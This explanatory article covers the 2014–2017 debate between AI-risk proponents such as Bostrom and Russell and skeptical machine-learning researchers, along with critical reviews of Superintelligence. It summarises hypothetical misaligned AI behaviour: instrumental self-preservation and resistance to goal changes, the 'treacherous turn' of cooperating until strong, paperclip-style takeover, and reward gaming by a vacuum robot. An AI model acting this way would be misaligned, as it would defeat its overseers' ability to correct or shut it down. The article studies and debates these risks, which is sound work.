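# Machine-learning researchers' skepticism of AI risk, 2014–2017, and the "Concrete Problems" reply

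## What was in dispute

Between 2014 and 2017, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagreed publicly about whether the technology might one day endanger humanity. The best-known warnings came from outside the field, from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Many leading researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI behind most of its recent progress, dismissed these warnings. In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated part of the worry as five research problems in machine learning.

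### How the systems learn

In machine learning, a person supplies examples and a general procedure that adjusts a program until its outputs fit the examples, instead of writing the program's rules directly as in conventional programming. The program is often a neural network, which is made of simple arithmetic units whose connection strengths, or parameters, can be adjusted. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), mentions a network that learned from sonar recordings to tell submarines, mines and sea life apart more accurately than human experts. Because nobody had to work out the distinguishing features beforehand, nobody can simply read the rules off the finished network.

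Training adjusts a model's parameters to make a quantity, called the objective function, as large or as small as possible. For a network that labels photographs, it might be the average error, L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i), where θ stands for the parameters, f_θ(x_i) is the network's answer for the i-th of n photographs, y_i is the correct label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the two. Training changes θ in small steps to lower L. If the designer cares about something that L does not measure, nothing in the procedure adjusts θ to achieve it.

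A reinforcement learning system learns from numerical rewards for its actions rather than from correct answers. It looks for a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the r terms are successive rewards and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Someone has to choose the reward, and it is easy to choose badly. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) repeats an example from the standard AI textbook, which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote. A robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up, rather than for a clean floor, will dump and collect the same dirt over and over if it can empty its container.

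Most of these ideas were decades old by 2014, but they had recently begun to work much better with many-layered ("deep") networks, much more data and faster processors. In 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and speech recognition and translation also improved greatly that decade. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in early 2014, combined deep networks with reinforcement learning. Its program learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen image and the score, and in March 2016 its AlphaGo system beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one.

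All of these systems were narrow, so a program that played Go could do nothing else. But public attitudes changed faster than the technology. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Ben Goertzel (2015) recalls that strangers used to call his work on human-level AI crazy, but that by 2015 they were as likely to ask whether Google had already built it the year before, and then whether it would kill everybody.

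### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September, according to Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014). It became a best-seller, which The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) presents as odd for such a dense book. Goertzel finds nearly all its core ideas in earlier or contemporary writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and credits Bostrom with giving them a systematic form. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field.

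1. Machines with general intelligence at the human level are possible. Bostrom has in mind common sense and an ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains. Enthusiasts have forecast such machines too early ever since the 1940s. He takes this to show that the engineering is harder than the pioneers thought, and to leave open how much harder.

2. Such machines could become far more capable than people. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid humans at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom treats its speed as a ratio, which Miles Brundage sets out in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book: the effort going into improvement, divided by the difficulty of improving further. Once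 a system does most of the work on itself, the effort rises with its own ability.

3. Their goals need not match ours. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Brundage's illustration is an agent as clever as Einstein that wants only to count the blades of grass in a yard. Good intentions on the designer's part may not help much. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, cites Bostrom's example of the instruction to make people smile, which a machine could satisfy by paralyzing their faces into a permanent grin.

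4. A mismatch would be dangerous even without malice. Whatever a system ultimately wants, it will usually do better by staying in operation, keeping its goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Bostrom calls this "instrumental convergence". In an interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), he imagined a superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible. It might eliminate people because they could switch it off, and because their atoms would make more paperclips.

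5. Correcting the mistake afterwards may be impossible. A system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist any attempt to change that goal. It might even cooperate while it is weak and stop once it is strong, a possibility that Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". People would then have only a limited window, before the system becomes powerful, in which to get its goals right.

6. So work on control should start early. The solution has to exist before the first superintelligence does, and nobody knows how long it will take to find.

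Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, states the conclusion as the claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is much weaker than a prediction. The first five steps also form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. A reader who gives each step an even chance, supposing the earlier ones true, ends up at about 3 percent. That is a low probability, but a high one for human extinction, and Bostrom holds that even a moderately small probability would warrant serious study.

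No step in the argument requires the machines to be near. Bostrom wrote that his argument did not assume that we are "on the threshold of a big breakthrough". Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), quote this to rebut a critic who had read him otherwise. They add that Bostrom thought the expert surveys he cited put too little probability on late arrival dates. Asked in his interview how long we have, he answered, "Nobody knows." This matters because, as Brundage complained, numerous op-eds tried to debunk the worry by listing what current systems could not do.

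### The warnings and the open letter

Most people heard a much shorter version of the argument. On 1 May 2014, while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, Hawking, Russell and colleagues wrote in *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence'* (2014) that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". In August, Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. On 24 October, he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we are summoning the demon". Kedmey (2014) reported this remark and Musk's call for international regulation in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. In December, Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen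 Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was calmer. Answering questions on the website Reddit on 28 January 2015, he expected machines to do many jobs for people first and to become intelligent enough to worry about "a few decades after that". He did not understand, he wrote, why some people were unconcerned. The BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* set his answer beside the opposite view of Eric Horvitz, a head of Microsoft's own research division, who did not think that people would lose control of such systems. (Gates has since hardened: The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) covers an essay of nearly 6,000 words in which he set out his concerns and proposed new taxes and bans.)

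These warnings conveyed alarm better than the reasoning behind it. A demon, for example, is malevolent, unlike Bostrom's paperclip machine. A researcher who knew only the headlines could reasonably think the worry came from a misunderstanding of what software is.

The open letter of January 2015 was much milder. It followed a conference held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January by the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement dated 11 January from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, reports over 70 initial signatories. The total later passed 8,000.

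The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is short. It calls for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explains that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions avoiding "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence. The signatories included three central figures in deep learning: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Bostrom, Musk, Hawking, Horvitz and DeepMind's founders also signed, as did Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and the critic whom Dafoe and Russell were answering in 2016. Two graduate students who signed, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, became co-authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone accepted Bostrom's argument, and a signatory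 who later mocked that argument had not necessarily changed his mind.

The letter came with a longer list of research topics by Russell and colleagues, which includes the vacuum cleaner example. Its short-term part covers jobs, the law on self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, and how to verify, secure and control AI software. The long-term part covers systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues justify research on these systems by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying when the chance of a fire is small but not negligible. As a caution against confident denials, they note that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. On 15 January Musk gave $10 million for grants to carry out the letter's program. According to Brundage, $1.5 million of it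 was to go toward a center led by Bostrom.

The main events of the four years were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2014 | Hawking, Russell and two other physicists publish their op-ed |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears in Britain |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk speaks of "summoning the demon" |
| 2 December 2014 | The BBC publishes Hawking's warning |
| 11 January 2015 | Announcement of the open letter |
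| 28 January 2015 | Gates sides with Musk |
| December 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| 21 June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears |
| September–November 2016 | Etzioni disputes Bostrom's use of surveys; Dafoe and Russell reply |
| January 2017 | A second Future of Life Institute conference, at Asilomar in California, produces a list of principles for AI |
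| July 2017 | Musk urges US governors to regulate AI; Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook calls doomsday talk irresponsible |

### Five things a skeptic could deny

"Skeptic" covers people who disagreed with the warnings for quite different reasons, and a reply that meets one reason may leave another untouched. A skeptic could deny any of five things:

1. that AI far more capable than people is possible;
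2. that it is near;
3. that it would be dangerous;
4. that anyone can do anything useful about it now;
5. that talking about the danger does more good than harm.

If such AI were impossible, the argument would fail, but few researchers claimed that it was. Among the well-known ones, Bengio came closest. In remarks that Brundage quotes, he suggested that intelligence may hit a "wall" of growing complexity, so that computers might match people and know more facts without ever becoming much more intelligent. He offered this as a hypothesis and added that nobody knew enough to do more than guess.

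The most familiar objection is probably that such AI is far away. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng made it well known by comparing worry about such AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. The objection does not refute Bostrom's argument by itself. Russell, one of the most prominent people warning of the risk, also expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. Distance is a reason to wait only if early work would be useless, perhaps because nobody can yet know what the eventual systems will look like. Skeptics often conflated these two claims, but a person can think the machines are distant and still favor starting now.

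To deny the danger, a skeptic has to reject some part of the argument between the third step and the fifth. Agar, for example, accepted that nobody yet knew how to control a superintelligence, but thought it rational to expect that ordinary progress in AI would produce a way to do so. Skeptics who claim only that nothing useful can be done now are disputing the last step, not the danger. The letter's signatories had already contradicted that claim by endorsing the statement that there were "concrete research directions that can be pursued today", though much of the accompanying list consisted of questions.

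The objection to talking about AI risk differs from the others because it could be correct even if every step of Bostrom's argument were sound. Warnings might frighten the public, invite clumsy regulation, or draw attention away from harms that existing systems already cause, and no finding about how machines behave could settle whether warnings have these effects. It is also hard to test in advance whether superintelligence is possible and when it might arrive, so the available evidence is forecasts and the field's track record. Experiments can more easily test whether it would be dangerous and whether early safety work is useful, provided that today's systems are a fair guide to much more capable ones.

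## What prominent researchers said in public

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng founded Google Brain, taught AI at Stanford, and then became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015 a reporter asked him about the warnings from Musk and Hawking. Ng replied, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said crowding and pollution might be killing people there centuries from now, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

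Ng compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars for at least two years, though his wording changed. In a May 2015 interview that Ciencia en Canoa (2015) reposted, he asked how anyone could "productively worry about this problem now". In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, an answer he wrote on Quora, he made the comparison about evil superintelligence and noted that nobody had landed on Mars. In March 2016 he made the same comparison about "killer robots" at a San Francisco conference, according to Higginbotham (2016) in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In a later Stanford talk that Lynch (2017) reported, he said the worry was only "a little bit like" the one about Mars.

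Ng explained his own choice of work in the first version, but in the Quora version he criticized anyone who worried at all. In the March 2015 thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people took AI risk seriously, argued over which he meant. One thought it was true that nobody knew how to work on the problem productively. Another answered that Ng had picked a comparison that made the whole subject look absurd. The 2016 remark supports the milder reading, since Ng added, "I don't object to people starting committees to study this", though he did not want to sit on one.

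The comparison bundles together five claims:

- AI that turns on people may be hundreds or thousands of years away.
- No realistic path leads to it from existing software.
- Intelligence is different from sentience, and most researchers Ng talked to did not think they were on a path to sentience.
- Nobody knows how to work on the problem productively.
- Job losses are a nearer and more serious problem.

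In his claims about timing and the missing path, Ng denied that such AI was near, and his best evidence was machine translation. English–Chinese systems had processed nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human learning works very differently and that human-level AI would require significantly different algorithms. The example shows that the systems of 2015 learned inefficiently, but it is weaker evidence about how good an inefficient method might become with more computing power or how soon somebody would find a better one.

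Ng used the claim about sentience to deny the danger, but Bostrom's paperclip machine does not have to be conscious. Dafoe and Russell likewise wrote in 2016 that the risk need not come from "spontaneous malevolent consciousness".

Ng argued that talk of AI risk was doing harm. He wrote on Quora that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". At Stanford he said that the hype was helping to "whitewash" job displacement, for which he suggested remedies such as a basic income or paying unemployed people to study. But concern about jobs is a reason against concern about superintelligence only if one takes money or attention from the other, and Ng gave no example of either going to the wrong problem.

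The Mars comparison best supports the claim that nobody can do useful work on AI risk yet. Someone planning housing for a crowded Martian city today would know almost nothing about its buildings, laws or technology, so the plan would probably be worthless.

The comparison is poor in other ways. A Martian population would grow visibly over generations, and the settlers could respond as it grew. Nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars, whereas companies were trying to build more capable AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, a skeptical Popular Science article from March 2015, reported that there were as many as 170 startups in the field and that Google had paid $400 million for DeepMind.

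### When it is safe to wait

Waiting for a clear warning about dangerous machines is safe if the warning comes early enough to finish the safety work before the machines arrive, and if people can recover from whatever goes wrong in the meantime.

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated that safety would probably take several decades of research and coordination. He wrote this in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in December 2014. He allowed that he might be wrong, and that the world might solve the problem once it drew near, as it did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a catalog of skeptical arguments and replies, similarly argues that the safety work might take even longer than building the machines, in which case researchers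 would need the time even if the machines are a long way off.

If the machines were centuries away, there would be ample time even for several decades of work, but it is hard to know that they are. Ng himself said in May 2015 that he could not tell what would happen in five years. The essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that important technologies have often seemed decades away five years before they arrived, even to scientists close to the work. A reader on the website MetaFilter objected that AI had instead been "ten years away" for longer than he had been alive. Both observations seem right, and together they make it risky to wait for a warning, because researchers who have seen so many false alarms could easily dismiss a real one.

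It is harder to say whether people could fix the problem as it appeared. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later argued that they could, because the dangers will not be sudden and there will be time to change course, as Schneier on Security reports. Most engineering has worked this way, but the approach would fail in the case of Bostrom's "treacherous turn", which provides no early accidents to learn from. Nobody in 2015 had evidence to show which view was right.

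Russell argued against putting off work on AI risk because advanced AI was far away. He and Dafoe pointed out that the same reasoning would also justify ignoring climate change. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as described in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, aliens email humanity to say that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. He also thought that safety should be part of AI research. In a statement that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), Russell compared AI to nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containing the reaction as one of their primary problems.

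These replies work against the argument that AI risk can be ignored because it is far away, but they are less effective against the objection that nobody knows where to start. Climate scientists know which gases to measure, and the humans in Russell's story have a message with a date on it, whereas an AI researcher in early 2015 had a general argument and some lists of open questions. Ng's objection could therefore stand even if Russell was right about distance, and the natural way to answer it was to produce problems that a machine-learning researcher could work on.

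### Distance and the shape of progress

Other well-known researchers also thought that human-level AI was far off, with different reasons and very different dates.

Yann LeCun gave his reasons in February 2014, before Bostrom's book appeared. He told Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time" and would eventually rival people, but that researchers had repeatedly underestimated the difficulty. He compared working with a new technique to driving in thick fog, where the driver thinks he is on an open highway but is in a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He said this had happened with several earlier methods and might happen with deep learning.

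LeCun also doubted the "singularity", the idea that AI progress will at some point run away. He objected on mathematical grounds, complaining that futurists assume growth meets no friction. If a quantity x grows in proportion to its own size, so that dx/dt = rx, it grows exponentially. Real processes tend to have some friction, and a simple friction term changes the equation to dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K). Then x follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that levels off at K. While x is much smaller than K, the two curves are almost identical, so no one can tell from early progress which curve they are on. A literal singularity requires faster than exponential growth, such as dx/dt = rx², for which x becomes infinite at a finite date.

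This is a good reason to distrust extrapolated curves, but it does not give the value of K. If progress levels off far above human ability, people still face machines much more capable than themselves, and Bostrom's argument holds even if nothing becomes infinite.

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years" in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014). He wrote that deep learning could find a category of things in videos that correlates with cats without any grasp of what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. He did not expect faster computers to close the gap. As a comparison, he noted that people had been building winged aircraft for over a century before anyone got one to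 land on a branch as a bird does, which took a better mathematical understanding of stalling as well as more computation. He thought the field might have AI with the intentions of a lizard within 30 years if it was "spectacularly lucky".

Yet Brooks wrote in the same essay that the time scale was "a completely open question". He cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI, made since 1950, which found that experts did no better than anyone else and that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years from the date of the prediction. He took this as a reason to relax, but it is an equally good reason to distrust a forecast of centuries.

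Brooks (2015) added in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* that "think" and "intelligence" are what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, into which people pack many meanings. That makes any predicted date for "human-level intelligence", early or late, hard to interpret.

Oren Etzioni made the boldest forecast in December 2014, in an essay that The Dragon's Tales' *TIme to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) reprints at length. He wrote that "full artificial intelligence" within 25 years was far less likely than an asteroid annihilating humanity. Impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs come roughly once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one in any 25 years is about one in four million. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about a technology, and he probably meant the line as rhetoric. In 2016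 he instead told GeekWire that the asteroid was likelier than AI turning evil, which he placed hundreds of years away.

In a passage quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Etzioni wrote that programs could not read elementary-school textbooks or pass fourth-grade science tests. He was right at the time, but programs now do both easily, and his observation could not support a 25-year forecast.

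Yoshua Bengio mostly avoided giving dates. In January 2016, in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), he said that people were "grossly overestimating" recent progress and that much more science remained to be done. Asked whether AI might start improving itself and slip out of control, he replied that machines did improve themselves, but very slowly, in specialized ways, and from millions of examples. This was a fair description of the training methods of the time. But Good's intelligence explosion concerns a machine that can do the work of an AI researcher, and Bengio's description does not show how fast progress would be once such a machine existed.

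LeCun's estimate remained much shorter than Brooks's. In April 2017 he told Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, that human-level machines were still decades off. Muehlhauser and Russell, who were among those issuing warnings, also expected it to take decades, so LeCun's estimate was closer to theirs than to Brooks's.

### Machines with no will of their own

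Etzioni's main argument was that people who feared AI had confused intelligence with autonomy. A calculator does not start making its own calculations, and IBM's Watson, which won *Jeopardy!*, had no wish to play another game. Computer viruses are autonomous, and some are frightening, but they are not intelligent. He thought the danger would come only from combining the two, and he saw no reason why greater intelligence would give a machine a will of its own.

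This denies the third of the five points, that advanced AI would be dangerous. It is a convincing reply to films about rebellious robots, but it largely fails as a reply to Bostrom, because his machine does harm in pursuing the goal it was given. Alexander complained that an expert had tried to reassure people by saying that computers will not create their own goals, when to readers of *Superintelligence* "this is exactly the problem".

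Part of Etzioni's point holds, because a program that only answers questions is safer than one that acts in the world. It therefore matters how easily the first becomes the second. In the LessWrong thread *[link] Etzioni* (SeekingEternity, 2014), a commenter called Kawoomba argued that the step is trivial, since a general problem-solver becomes an agent once it is put in a loop and given the task of making the trains run on time. Another, chaosmage, agreed with the conclusion but thought that people worried about AI had never properly shown that general intelligence and autonomy must go together, and so had not given Etzioni enough reason to agree. Etzioni was not dismissing safety research when he dismissed the films. Muehlhauser mentioned in the same thread that Etzioni had in 1994 co-written one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety.

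Brooks's version of the argument was about malice. He wrote that to be evil toward people, a machine would need intentions, an understanding of human motives, and hands or tools good enough to outmaneuver us. His own Roomba had none of these. When its sensor detects dirt rattling in the airflow, it circles the spot until the noise drops below a set level, but it does not know that houses or people exist, or that its purpose is to clean people's houses. Brooks found this ignorance comforting, but the same ignorance causes the problem with Russell's textbook vacuum cleaner, which dumps its dirt in order to collect it again. A machine that does not know what its instructions are for can produce a bad result by following them, and it will do more damage if it is powerful.

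In February 2016, LeCun wrote a half-joking Facebook post about AI risk, which Muehlhauser (2016) reprints in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a 1,000-horsepower car with no brakes and an engine that nobody can turn off. He added that if someone did build a malevolent general AI, a specialized AI could destroy it because it would be devoted entirely to that task. Muehlhauser assumed that LeCun was joking about one AI destroying the other, and replied to the rest. He agreed that any danger was probably decades away, but said he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolence.

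He quoted Russell's account of the worry. If a system optimizes something that depends on only k of the n variables it controls, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", Russell wrote, and people may care about some of those. For example, if a machine divides a fixed budget among n uses and its score rewards spending on only k of them, every dollar spent elsewhere lowers the score. The highest-scoring plan therefore spends nothing on the other n − k, even if one of them is keeping people alive. The designer's one mistake is an incomplete objective, which is much more common than building a car without brakes.

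LeCun gave a more considered reply around 2017, when an interviewer for Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun* asked him about a case of this kind. A hedge fund tells a program to maximize returns, and the program finds that the best way is to buy up food and then destroy the rest of the world's supply. LeCun answered that companies already maximize profits and that laws keep them from wrecking the economy. He said the same would happen with AI, and that making it reliable would take time, as it took time to learn "how to build airplanes that don't crash".

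This argument is much better than the one about brakes because it starts from the premise that a badly chosen objective can cause harm and includes ways to limit the damage. Its weakness is the comparison with companies and airplanes. Laws restrain companies partly because no company is more capable than the society around it, and engineers made airplanes safe by studying crashes that didn't threaten the rest of humanity.

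### Fear, hype and discussion

Several of these researchers thought the warnings did harm. Bengio told *Popular Science* in early 2015 that people in his field worried instead about "the fear-mongering". He thought it confused the public and might drive away students and investors, and he was afraid that someone who believed the claims of extreme danger might attack researchers. Etzioni warned that unjustified fear could lead people to constrain AI and lose advances that would save lives. Brooks called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering" and "an immense waste of time". LeCun disliked hype, which he said had killed AI four times in five decades.

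LeCun and Bengio nevertheless favored discussing the risk. In Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), LeCun called Musk's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". Alexander quotes him at more length. Even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, LeCun said, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines", as biologists had done before genetic engineering was in wide use. When Knight suggested that it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI, Bengio replied, "Absolutely. We ought to be talking about these things." He was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and unemployment than about a takeover. (Bengio later changed his mind about the larger risk.)

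The positions of the five men on the five points were roughly these:

| | Possible? | Near? | Dangerous? | Useful work now? | Does talk help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Yes, some day | No, perhaps hundreds of years away | Saw no realistic path to a threat | No | No, it hides job losses |
| LeCun | Yes, but doubted a singularity | No, decades away | Only after many design errors | Yes, precautions and guidelines | Yes, without the hype |
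| Etzioni | Not addressed in the 2014 essay | No | No, intelligence is not autonomy | Signed the 2015 letter, which says yes | No, fear could hold AI back |
| Brooks | Left open | No, most likely centuries away | Not for a few hundred years | No | No |
| Bengio | Suspected a ceiling | No, much science still missing | Doubted fast self-improvement | Signed the 2015 letter, which says yes | Yes, without the fear-mongering |

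The only claim that all five researchers rejected was that the machines were near, which Bostrom had not claimed. They disagreed about whether anyone could usefully start work.

### Two lists of researchers

In May 2015 the argument turned to who counted as an expert. Ramez Naam, a writer who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers. He quoted four people who were: Etzioni, LeCun, Ng, and Michael Littman of Brown University, who thought that fears of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were unrealistic. Naam also argued that companies have little reason to build sentient machines, because nobody wants a self-driving car that has opinions and might ask for a raise. That may be true, but buyers do want a car that drives without supervision,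 and such a car could cause harm if it had a bad objective, even without being sentient.

Alexander accused Naam and several journalists of quoting the same few skeptics, and answered with a longer list of ten living researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its risks. Besides Russell, they included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning, said that future AIs "will not be under our control". Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, called Russell's concerns reasonable. David McAllester, a professor in Chicago, thought it prudent to consider the problem because nobody could predict the date, but he also expected early general systems to be safe enough to serve as a test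 bed.

The list shows that a well-informed researcher could take superintelligence seriously, but not all ten were necessarily worried about it. Alexander's criteria allowed anyone with strong views on either a near-term singularity or extreme risk. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, qualified even though he looked forward to robots as humanity's heirs.

Alexander himself did not think the two lists represented two camps. He wrote that skeptics kept saying that human-level AI is nowhere near and that banning AI research would be stupid. People who worried about AI risk agreed with both points. He thought both sides also wanted a few bright people to begin preliminary work and nobody to panic. They disagreed about "when we should start preparing", which depended mostly on whether AI might improve so suddenly that there would be no time to respond.

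He was right about LeCun, and about Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom the press often cast as a skeptic. Horvitz had told National Public Radio that the stakes justified time and effort even if the chance of such scenarios was small. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the 2015 open letter, is another example. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he said that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" but that defining the problem was a job for "a few people".

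Alexander's description does not fit everyone, however. Brooks thought the subject was a waste of time, and Etzioni rejected the reasoning behind the danger as well as its predicted date. Ng tolerated other people's committees, but that is far from wanting such work done. Even researchers who agreed that "a few people" should work on the problem could still disagree widely about how much it mattered, since one might want three people on it while another might think humanity's survival depended on their success.

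LeCun's apparent position depends heavily on which of his remarks a writer quotes. Naam and Alexander apparently drew on the same answers he gave to *Popular Science*. Naam quoted his remark that most people who ask whether a superintelligent machine might remove its own safeguards are not AI researchers, while Alexander quoted the passage about precautionary measures. The magazine's print edition reported that LeCun stressed that human-level AI was a difficult, "if not hopeless", goal, although he had said a year earlier that it was a matter of time.

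Other selections were looser. Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, presented five "voices" for the view that the worries were overblown. One was an economist writing about which jobs machines can replace, and another was an ethicist writing about responsibility for armed drones. Neither passage mentions superintelligence. The passage from Littman was the same remark that Naam used two months later.

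The quotations record reasons specific enough to examine, namely the inefficiency of translation systems, the S-shaped curve, the calculator and the airplane, but they are poor evidence of how common a view was. The *Popular Science* article that quoted Selman called researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence an "extreme minority" without counting them. Alexander got help with his list from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which had an interest in making concern look common. Naam and Alexander each chose people for what they had already said, so their lists of four and ten names don't show what proportion of researchers held either view.

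## Written critiques of the superintelligence argument

Two skeptics set out their reasoning at length in reviews of *Superintelligence*. Ernest Davis, a New York University computer scientist who works on common-sense reasoning, reviewed the book in October 2014, and Neil Lawrence, then a professor of machine learning at Sheffield, reviewed it in May 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) cites both men for the complaint that talk of extreme scenarios leads to discussions that "lack precision".

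The people they criticized took notice. Muehlhauser gave Davis feedback on his review, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford invited Lawrence to give a seminar. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied to Davis at length in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015). He called the review one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's assumptions that he had seen.

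### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, called the opening chapters of Bostrom's book the best survey of their subject he had read. His first complaint was that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single number with almost no upper limit. Bostrom models the rate at which a machine's intelligence improves as effort divided by difficulty. In the simplest case, the machine improves itself, so effort is proportional to its intelligence I, and difficulty is a constant k. Then dI/dt = I/k, and I grows exponentially. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but he thought the forecast of a rapid rise from human to superhuman intelligence depended on it.

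Bensinger replied that Bostrom had described his equations as "intended for illustration only" and had said one could represent abilities in many dimensions instead. Bensinger preferred the philosopher David Chalmers's version of Good's argument, which replaces intelligence with skill at programming and adds that other reasoning skills tend to improve along with it.

A simple model shows how far this reply holds. Suppose that AI research takes programming skill x and experimental skill y, and that the effective effort equals whichever is smaller. If y cannot improve, x grows exponentially only until it overtakes y. From then on dx/dt = y/k, which is constant, so growth is steady rather than explosive. A runaway is therefore possible even if intelligence is not a single number, but only if no essential skill stops improving. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*,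 a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, also predicts fast growth unless there is a bottleneck, and concedes that Bostrom's chapter needed models of this kind. Bensinger listed the possibility of repeated stalls among the questions that matter, but did not show that they would not happen. Davis's objection therefore counts against a sudden explosion, but much less against a slow rise to the same level, which would give people longer to respond.

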